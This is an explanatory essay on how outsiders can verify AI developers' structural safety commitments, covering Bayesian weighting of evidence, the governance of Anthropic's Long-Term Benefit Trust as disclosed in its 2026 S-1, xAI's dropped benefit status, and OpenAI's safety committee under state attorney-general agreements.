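# Verifying AI developers' structural safety commitments from outside

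## What it means to verify a safety commitment from outside

A structural safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer about who holds power in the company, what resources it reserves for safety, or which procedure it must follow before it acts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their competitors have made many such promises. Between them, they have set up a trust that elects directors, authorized a committee to stop a model's release, pledged computing power to safety research, and published policies meant to bind their later decisions.

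Promises about how a model behaves are in one respect easier to verify than structural commitments. If a developer promises that its chatbot will refuse to help with a biological weapon, anyone with an account can test this directly, though imperfectly, by asking for that help. But outsiders can't find out by talking to a chatbot whether a committee could have blocked its release. Evidence of that has to come from documents, people, or physical facts such as the use of data centers, and the developer controls most of it.

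*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which predates most of these commitments, observed that people outside an organization are often poorly placed to judge whether a developer's actions match its stated principles. It urged developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can support or undermine, and acknowledged that some important claims could never be checked. The verification gap is the difference between what a developer has promised and what outsiders can establish about that promise.

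*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Some commitments are not specific enough to verify. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a clause in Anthropic's policy saying that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which the company could not breach whatever it did. The paper recommends that developers name the conditions that trigger a consultation, so that a reviewer has something to test. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, also asks developers to distinguish their plans from their binding commitments and to demonstrate that they do what they announce.

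### The levers

A lever is a single structural device whose purpose is to make a developer act more safely. Six of them recur.

- A developer can take the legal form of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.
- It can hand control of the board to people with no financial stake in the company, as Anthropic has done through its Long-Term Benefit Trust.
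- It can give some body a veto over releases, a power that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee holds.
- It can reserve a share of its computing power for safety research, which otherwise competes with products for the same chips.
- It can publish a frontier safety policy, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do on finding them; 16 developers promised one at the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).
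- It can protect reporting channels, so that employees who see a breach can tell the board, a regulator or the public without losing their jobs or their shares.

The levers depend on one another. A committee with a veto is of little use if bad test results never reach it, and the employees who would report those results need some protection.

### Existence, use and effect

Whether a developer "has" a lever involves three questions: whether the lever exists, whether anyone uses it, and whether it changes decisions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) similarly directs prosecutors to consider whether a company's compliance program is well designed, has the resources and power to function, and works in practice.

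*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on organizations, distinguishes two ways a policy can fail. In a policy–practice gap, an organization has a policy but doesn't carry it out, while in a means–ends gap it carries out the policy diligently but the outcome stays the same. The review treats the means–ends gap as more prevalent and consequential, and finds that organizations with this gap grow ever more complex internally. The number of committees a developer has is therefore a poor measure of whether its safety commitments work, because it can add one each year and still make decisions as before.

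Take a release veto. Suppose a developer announces that a safety committee of its board can halt any launch.

The evidence that the veto exists is the charter, bylaw or resolution that grants it, together with the list of committee members. A careful reader would check whether the committee can bind the chief executive or only advise, who can remove its members, and who can amend the document. There may be public records of much of this.

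To verify that a company used its safety committee for a given model, an outsider needs records showing whether the committee met before the launch, which test results it had, and how it voted. Minutes, approval emails and escalation threads would settle this, and interviews with those present might too. Companies seldom publish such records. Even a full set would not show whether the committee influences decisions, because a committee that approves whatever management proposes also meets, reads and votes.

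The committee's effect is the hardest to show, because it requires comparing a decision with the one that would have been made without the committee. The best evidence would be a launch plan that was fixed before the meeting and visibly different afterwards. It would also help if, as Belfield (2025) suggests in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, developers declared before a training run which teams would test the model and how long they would have, and outsiders compared the declaration with what happened. But a veto may also work without being used, because managers who expect a refusal hold the model back or fix it first. Only testimony from those managers, or drafts of the abandoned plan, would reveal this.

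Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is whether a company follows its own safety policy, from adequacy, which is whether following the policy would contain the risk. Verification does not address adequacy, so a developer could be verified as keeping every structural commitment it has made even if those commitments are too weak to contain the risk.

### Who counts as outside

Outsiders are people who depend on what a developer chooses, or is obliged, to show them. Being outside is therefore a matter of degree, and people within the company can be outsiders too. Homewood and colleagues count directors, senior managers and employees on unrelated projects among those who may not know whether the company follows its own policy. The four most important groups outside the company see very different information.

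The public, including journalists and academic researchers, sees only published policies, official filings, the reports that accompany new models, and the models themselves. Homewood and colleagues list 24 sources a compliance reviewer might use and rate only two as public: the company's own publications and access to its models. They also warn that a review confined to high-level governance material, such as organization charts and board minutes, gives limited assurance because it can miss gaps between written rules and daily conduct. Ratings based on published text have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 0% for oversight bodies beyond its board because its policy mentions none. The developer would have received the same score if it had an active committee that the policy left out.

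Investors see more, but mostly about the company's finances. Large shareholders in a private company can negotiate for accounts, forecasts and sometimes a board seat, and they may read the shareholder agreements that set out how a special voting arrangement can end. In return, they usually owe the company confidentiality, and they have no particular reason to ask whether a safety committee met.

Regulators can require developers to disclose information that other outsiders can only request. California's SB 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, requires large developers to send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services receives these assessments as confidential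 summaries, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state therefore learns more than the public does, but it relies on summaries that the developers write. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own safety framework. According to the same analysis, amendments exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for companies of this size.

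Auditors who work under confidentiality can see more than other outsiders, but how much they see depends on the terms of the engagement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) describes four levels of assurance. A lowest-level audit lasts a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. It takes the company's statements largely at face value, so it cannot detect whether the company's practice differs from its documents. At the next level, which costs $1 million or more, auditors spend months reviewing samples of decision records and records of how the company allocates computing power, and talking to staff from several departments. They could then confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model, but they could miss problems in whatever they did not sample, and a company determined to hide something probably could. The top two levels, which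 aim to catch deliberate deception, were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026.

People outside an audit see the auditor's conclusion but not most of the evidence behind it. They therefore have to place some of their trust in the auditor instead of the developer, and the auditor may want to keep a large client. Homewood and colleagues add that employees may censor themselves in interviews because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the launch.

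### How much an indicator is worth

An indicator is an observation that serves as evidence about whether a developer is keeping a commitment. An observation supports the hopeful reading only if it fits that reading better than it fits the alternative, so collecting indicators that are merely consistent with the hopeful reading should not increase confidence. For a lever, the alternative is that it is hollow, meaning it exists on paper but would stop nothing that management wanted to do.

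Probability theory makes this exact. Odds are another way to write a probability, so that 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The rule for revising a belief is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if the lever works) / P(evidence if it is hollow)

The prior odds express an observer's belief before the observation, and the posterior odds express it afterward. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the observation should change the belief. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

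An observer might think a board's control over its chief executive is equally likely to be real or only nominal. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Observation | Probability if the lever works | Probability if it is hollow | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published charter | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |
| A documented overruling of the chief executive | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 94% |
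| No documented overruling | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 42% |

The charter is very weak evidence that a board works, because nearly every company with a hollow board would publish one too. A documented case of the board overruling the company is strong evidence, even though most working boards would never produce one, because a hollow board would do so very rarely. The absence of such a case should lower an observer's confidence only slightly, since it is the likely result whether the board works or not.

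The result also depends on the observer's starting point. A skeptic who begins at 20% would move to about 22% on reading the charter and to 79% on learning of the overruling. The chance that the event was staged matters too. If companies with hollow boards sometimes arranged a harmless public defeat for the chief executive, and this raised the probability of seeing an overruling at such a company from 0.02 to 0.10, the ratio would fall from 15 to 3 and the observer who began at 50% would reach only 75%.

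*What Do Boards Really Do?*, by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, suggests that if a board has never publicly overruled its chief executive, that is only weak evidence against the board. The study examined the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government holds a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive in only 3.3% of votes, but in 63% of meetings they asked for more information, took an initiative of their own or departed from the chief executive's line. Four chief executives left during the period, and the boards had clearly forced out at least two of them, which nobody could have learned from public data. The sample is small and unusual, and none of the companies was an AI developer.

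It also shows how disclosure could make silence more informative. Suppose the 0.30 in the table comes from a 60% chance that a working board overrules its chief executive at some point and a 50% chance that the public hears about it if it does. For a hollow board, suppose the chances are 4% and 50%. If the law made every overruling public, the probability of silence would be 0.40 under a working board and 0.96 under a hollow one. Silence would then lower the belief that the board works to 29% instead of 42%.

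Intelligence analysts have long used the same idea, which Heuer (1999) calls diagnosticity in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles for CIA staff. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he gives the example of a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. In a worked example on whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, he gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement on the question, because Saddam might have said the same thing whatever he intended. Heuer also recommends noting how easily someone could fake or conceal each item of evidence, and he gives more weight to evidence that contradicts a hypothesis than to evidence that agrees with it. By that standard, the release of a model over a safety committee's recorded veto would be stronger evidence against a developer's commitment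 than many charters would be in its favor.

Records that are easy to produce therefore provide little evidence, and collecting many of them helps less than one might expect. Ten independent records, each as weak as the charter, would together raise an observer's confidence from 50% to about 75%. But a charter, the blog post that announces it and the transparency report that describes it are hardly independent, so an observer who has read the charter learns almost nothing from the other two.

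A safety commitment's value as a signal depends on what the developer would lose if the commitment were empty. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. It counts public commitments among these, under the heading of tying one's hands. But if outsiders cannot detect a breach, a developer loses little or nothing by breaking a public promise, and the promise becomes another record that is easy to produce. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, accordingly want companies to disclose, in a form that others can verify, how they meet their commitments.

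### Four ways of learning more

Outsiders who want better evidence than a developer's own publications have four ways to get it. They can use a proxy measure, an observable quantity that stands in for a hidden one. For example, they can count published safety papers when they cannot see how much computing power went into safety research. They can rely on attestation, in which a tamper-resistant device or a person with inside access confirms a stated fact about the developer. They can use testimony from current and former employees who saw a safety mechanism work or fail and whose contracts leave them free to describe it. They can also press for compelled disclosure, in which the law requires developers to report particular facts and penalizes false statements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53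 also penalizes false statements about those frameworks.

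## What company filings show about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees now choose most of the company's board. Outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the trust until October 26, 2026, when Anthropic made it public as an exhibit to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Before then, outsiders had pieced the arrangement together from the company's own descriptions and Delaware state records.

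### Three years of partial disclosure

Anthropic's web page *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced the trust in 2023 as an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic wrote that it had designed the arrangement to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. It had also amended its charter to create a new kind of stock, Class T, which only the trust would hold. This stock would let the trustees elect some of the directors at first and a majority later.

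*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives a fuller account, including three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and stockholders could amend it together. The trustees and directors could also amend it, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, which the designers presented as a failsafe against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

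Neither account gave the size of that supermajority, on which the trust's strength depended. If holders of 60% of the stock could rewrite the agreement, a few large investors might strip the trustees of their powers after any decision they disliked. A threshold of 95% would make this nearly impossible. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted this omission. It counted three public sources of information about the trust and quoted another clause, which allowed stockholders with a "sufficient percentage" of the equity for a "sufficient period" to enforce the agreement. The post said of this clause, "I don't know what this means." The trust existed, but outsiders could not tell whether it could do anything that stockholders opposed.

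The next evidence came from Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated. The state keeps every company's certificate of incorporation, or charter, and sells copies to anyone. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, cites copies of Anthropic's certificates that were in an online folder by October 2025. Unlike a web page, the certificate legally binds the company. It sets the company's public purpose, "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity," lists each class of stock with its votes, and includes voting thresholds. But Delaware does not record who owns how many shares, so readers still could not work out which investors, acting together, would reach a threshold.

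Certificates also refer to documents that the state does not hold. An earlier version of Anthropic's certificate required either 61% of the directors or one investor-elected director to approve certain matters, which were listed in a secret agreement, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, October 7, 2026).

The same post reconstructed the seven-seat board from the certificate as Anthropic had amended it in September 2026. Common stockholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that investors had bought, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had four seats. It had filled three with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The announcement of Liddell's appointment had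 not mentioned who chose him, so loops inferred by elimination that the trust had.

In the certificate, loops found nothing that let other stockholders overrule the trustees. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Any mechanism for dismantling the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. The certificate also implied that the trust had signed a "Voting Agreement," another unpublished contract, which might have bound it to appoint particular directors. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still called the trust opaque.

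### Who votes on what

The S-1 came four days later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) counts 33 exhibits, including five charter and bylaw documents, the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders. The proposed charter, which took effect with the listing in November, divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits | How it ends |
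|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None | No expiry date |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of the other directors | None | When fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None | A holder who joins a rival loses it |
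| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | No conversion or expiry |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |

The trust's power comes entirely from its Class T stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and has held that right since February 2026. The trust has no vote on other stockholder business and cannot itself order the company to do anything. Trustees who dislike what management is doing have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them. Under the September certificate, as loops read it, the company also had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring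 a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's summary says the trust can stop company decisions, but loops describes it as acting through the directors. Anthropic's safety policy separately gives the trust a role in approving some risk reports.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that one of the trust's seats carries additional approval requirements under the proposed charter. Without that seat, the trust chooses three of seven directors, one short of a majority, so anyone who can withhold the approval can also delay the trust's majority.

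Class F gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders therefore prevail even if every Class A holder votes against them. The press had reported in September that Anthropic was preparing such shares, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at only about 2% of the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if no majority of the founders can agree on a position, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A stock. Issuing new stock cannot dilute the Class F share's voting power.

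Therefore, neither the founders nor the trust can fill the whole board. The founders also can't use their majority to rewrite the charter on their own, because Delaware law requires the board to approve an amendment before stockholders vote on it.

Anthropic also planned for the loss of either special share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report of October 2026, explains that once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with elections staggered as in the U.S. Senate. An outsider who won the general vote would then need several years to replace the directors elected by that vote. If the Class T share passed to someone with no loyalty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions.

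### Overriding the trust, and suing to enforce it

Class E stock is the part of the design that most directly affects who can overrule the trustees. On the S-1's cover, Anthropic describes it only as stock for employees that carries a vote on "certain limited matters." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the full filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On that reading, overruling the trustees is one of the matters employees can vote on, and the founders can't do it without their votes.

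There is a reasonable case for an override of this kind. The trustees choose their own successors, so without an override, nobody could correct five people who misused their control of the board. Employees know the company well, and many may care about its mission, but they also depend on Anthropic for their pay and work for the founders who would be asking for their votes. Rijo reports that Class E stock disappears when its holder joins a rival, so a safety researcher who left in protest to work for a competitor would lose the vote.

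The designers' 2023 account described a failsafe that required a supermajority of stockholders, with a threshold that rose over time. Under the terms it described, the trustees and directors could also amend the agreement together until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, which happened in February 2026.

The trust agreement also specifies who may sue if someone breaks it. Sharma reports that the trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce it. To sue, any other investor or group of investors must have held at least 10% of the voting power of what the agreement calls "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for a year, and must stay above that level until the lawsuit ends. The calculation excludes the trustees' own shares and the Class F share.

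This requirement is demanding, by a rough calculation. Lichtenberg gives 846.8 million shares as about 5% of the company, so the total is near 17 billion. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, and both hold Class N stock, which has no general vote. Together with the Class N stock that Anthropic placed in its own public benefit fund, these holdings make up about a third of the company. If they don't count toward the threshold, 10% of the remaining shares is about 1.1 billion, which would cost about $100 billion at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. Excluding other partners' Class N stock would lower that figure somewhat. Someone who first bought shares at the listing could not qualify before November 2027.

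The founders could easily meet the threshold. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or nearly 1.7 billion in total. They can also sue through Class F. Insiders and the trustees are therefore best placed to enforce the agreement. According to Sharma, the general public, whose long-term benefit the trust is supposed to protect, has no right to enforce it.

Sharma adds that these limits apply to enforcing the trust, not to every stockholder remedy. Delaware's public benefit corporation statute sets a much lower threshold for a different claim. In a listed company, stockholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. But the statute protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and not wholly unreasonable, so such a suit would seldom succeed. It would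 also concern the directors' judgment, and would not help a plaintiff who believed that the founders had interfered with the trustees.

### Which doubts the exhibits settled

The exhibits let outsiders read the trust agreement and confirm that the trust's right to elect a majority of the board is already in force. They also show that the "sufficient percentage" and "sufficient period", which were unclear when the Effective Altruism Forum post was written, are 10% and one year. Zinner reports from the prospectus that the trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, and serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals.

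Critics' main worry had been that investors could overrule the trust. The S-1 also shows that Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, have no general vote, and that Class A holders can't outvote the founders. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, the founders and staff are the groups that could defeat the trustees. This arrangement protects the trust well against a shareholder revolt over lost profits, but much less if the founders want to release a model, the trustees' directors object, and most of the company sides with the founders.

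Rijo's inventory lists a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement but no voting agreement, so it doesn't settle whether the contract that loops noticed ever constrained the trust's choice of directors. Companies may also redact contract terms that they consider both confidential and immaterial. Anthropic redacted its commercial agreements extensively, including the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. Those targets could matter for safety, because a company that loses financing when it misses a revenue goal has a reason not to delay a release.

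No exhibit could show how the trust would act in a dispute. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over only when enough of them leave. The documents are equally consistent with that forecast and with a trust that already influences management in private.

### What a roster shows

Lists of directors and trustees are the easiest evidence about the trust to gather, since anyone can compile them from announcements and filings. They are most useful for finding vacancies. In early October 2026, the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors. By loops's reading of the certificate, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. The trust had the power to elect a majority, but it had left its fourth seat empty since May. This is almost the only public evidence of how the trust has used its main power, and it reflects poorly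 on the trust. The trustees may have been searching carefully for a candidate, though, which a list of names would not show.

The trustees also change. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had joined the trust. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, followed in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Lichtenberg's list of late October names Bernanke, Stubbs, Richard Fontaine and the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, and gives the fifth seat as vacant. Cuéllar's absence from the list shows that he left within nine months of joining, but not why. The reason could be anything from a new job to a quarrel.

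The trustees' backgrounds can be compared with the expertise Anthropic says they have in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Shah runs a global health organization and Fontaine a national security think tank. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security. The last three fields are clearly represented, but none of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety, at least as Lichtenberg describes them. Mowshowitz therefore regards the trust as a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Judgment and independence may matter more than technical knowledge if the trustees' main task is to choose directors. But trustees who cannot assess a safety argument will depend on someone else to do it, and most of the experts on Anthropic's models work for Anthropic.

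The roster also shows how close the two bodies are. The trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. According to the Reuters report, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, which the trustees must notify before they appoint a new trustee. This gives a founder the chance to object before the trustees decide, but not to veto their choice.

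The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. Outsiders can check that the committee exists and who sits on it. But the roster doesn't include minutes or votes, so they can't learn from it how often the committee meets, whether it has ever asked management to delay a model, or how management responded. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study of Israeli board minutes suggests that boards exert most of their influence through such requests and hardly ever by formally voting down the chief executive.

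### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the company's own assessment of whether it is keeping to its purpose. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that the company has made significant progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." The report, which is to appear every year, assesses the company under five headings, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and closes with a commentary from the trust. Delaware law requires only that a public benefit corporation send its stockholders a statement about its public benefit at least every two years, and it does not require outside verification.

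This is self-reporting, because the company defines success, selects the evidence and judges the result. Outsiders could check some of the evidence. According to the foreword, the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces a situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, and security specialists used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The WHO could confirm or deny the first claim, and the software's maintainers could check a sample of the flaws. These examples show that the product is useful, but they provide no evidence about who controls Anthropic, because a company with a powerless trust could truthfully report them all. None of the five headings concerns the company's own governance.

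The trustees' commentary deserves more attention. Trustees have inside access and no financial interest in the company, so a statement from them comes close to the attestation described earlier. Praise is likely whether or not the trust is effective, since trustees could write it sincerely if they had never been refused anything or had never asked for anything. A commentary that disputed the company's rating of itself, or described a request that management had turned down, would be much stronger evidence. Such candor is harder because the commentary appears in the company's own report, where it takes up about two pages at the back, and the trustees have no separate publication in which they regularly account for how they used their votes.

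### Why a securities filing carries more weight than a blog post

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports an offer price of $83, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion. Selling shares to the public made the company liable for what it had written in the registration statement, including the passages on the trust.

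The main source of that liability is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. People who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, so the banks selling the shares had their own reasons to check that the trust elects a majority of the board. Making a deliberately false statement can also be a crime.

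A blog post from a private company carries far less legal risk. Investors can sue over a false post under general securities fraud rules, but they must show that the company made the false statement knowingly or recklessly. People who own no stock usually cannot sue under securities law.

The odds rule from the previous section shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company whose trust elects a board majority has a 95% chance of saying so, whether in a blog post or an S-1. A company whose trust does not might still have a 30% chance of making the claim in a blog post, but only a 1% chance of making it in an S-1. An observer who initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true would reach 76% after reading it in a blog post, or 99% after reading it in an S-1 instead.

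The exhibits are even more reliable than the text around them. The prospectus describes the trust, but the trust agreement is the contract a court would enforce, so a reader who has it does not need to rely on the company's description.

These guarantees cover only certain kinds of statement. On the S-1's cover, Anthropic gives the founders' share of the general vote as 50.1%, which is either true or false. Its wording about the trust is looser. The trust "is intended to operate as an independent body," it "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, and its purpose is "to help ensure" that the company balances its goals responsibly. The statement about intention could still be true even if the trustees proved deferential. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) calls the result "wiggle room" on the company's central promise.

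Risk factors, the long list of warnings in every prospectus, also weaken the evidence. A company is harder to sue over a problem it warned investors about, so its lawyers list everything that might go wrong. Lichtenberg quotes a warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote." This warning is informative because the charter's voting rules confirm it. A reader would learn almost nothing from a general warning that the governance structure might not achieve its aims.

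The law also protects investors rather than the public. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and damages depend on how much money the buyers lost. If management ignored the trustees' advice about a dangerous model, that might never affect the share price. The company would then owe little in damages for leaving the advice out of the prospectus, however much it mattered to everyone else. The cover also carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

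Listing does create a continuing stream of records. For example, Rao (2026) disclosed in *Form 4* that Anthropic's chief financial officer had sold 830,000 shares on November 27 for about $75 million. No equivalent form exists for a safety committee's decisions. The closest rule requires a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days and, if the director resigned over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, to describe the disagreement. If a director chosen by the trust quit over an unsafe release, the company would therefore have to disclose the disagreement, provided its executives knew that this was the reason. The rule does not cover trustees, so if one of them resigned in protest, the public might see only that their name was no longer on the list of trustees.

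### State registries and the case of xAI

State registries are often the only official source on a private company's legal form. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a status similar to Anthropic's in Delaware. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up the status without announcing it, and that Nevada's corporate records revealed the change.

The registry was valuable in this case because its authoritative record contradicted what people still believed about the company. Its main weakness is that it doesn't notify the public when a company changes its form, so the change went unnoticed until somebody looked. A registry entry also provides little evidence of how a legal duty was used or what effect it had. It can show that xAI's directors no longer had a legal duty to weigh a public benefit, but not whether that duty had ever altered a decision.

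Anthropic would find it much harder to drop its public benefit status quietly. It would have to amend its charter, which requires a stockholder vote, and as a listed company it would have to inform its stockholders beforehand and report the result to the SEC.

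## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to halt a release

OpenAI is still a private company, so outsiders have no prospectus for it as they do for Anthropic. The most detailed public account of who can stop OpenAI from releasing a model comes from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware and based in California. When it later sought to convert its business into a public benefit corporation, both attorneys general reviewed the plan, and in October 2025 they agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

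The restructuring left two organizations with similar names. OpenAI Group PBC ("the company" below) builds and sells the models. The OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit, controls the company and held about 26% of it, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's.

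### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes how the foundation keeps control of the company through a special class of company stock, Class N (unrelated to the Anthropic stock of the same name). Class N gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The word "sole" covers only appointments, so other stockholders might also be able to remove directors. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or, with narrow exceptions, to create other shares that vote on directors.

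The SSC oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. When directors on the committee or the company's board decide a safety question, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' profits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly identical commitments, which Delaware obtained before issuing its "statement of no objection."

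A San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the California memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she was "not shy" about suing if she had to. However, a member of the public who suspected a breach would have to persuade one of the two states' attorneys general to act, and both officials know much more than the public does.

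| Commitment | What the public can see | What else the attorneys general can see |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation appoints the company's directors | The company's charter and lists of directors | California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to losing this right |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety questions | A clause in the company's charter | Whatever they ask about at meetings |
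| The SSC has an approval right over the company's safety decisions | The memorandum's one-sentence description | California gets the contract that grants the right, and any material amendment |
| The SSC can halt a release | The memorandum, and testimony from the committee's chair | California gets advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority |
| The company makes progress toward its mission | A public report at least once a year | Quarterly meetings with senior company staff, and meetings twice a year with foundation directors |

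The contract in the third row matters most. The memorandum describes it as giving the SSC "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders don't know what that practice was or how the contract defines a safety decision. The definition might cover only product launches, or it could also include training runs, the company's internal use of unreleased models, and military contracts.

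The attorneys general also have limited oversight. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general about changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require it to report when the committee uses that authority. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review major transactions, such as a change of control, not a model's release. California also agreed to the restructuring relying "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told it. The memorandum does not require the officials to publish anything they learn at quarterly meetings.

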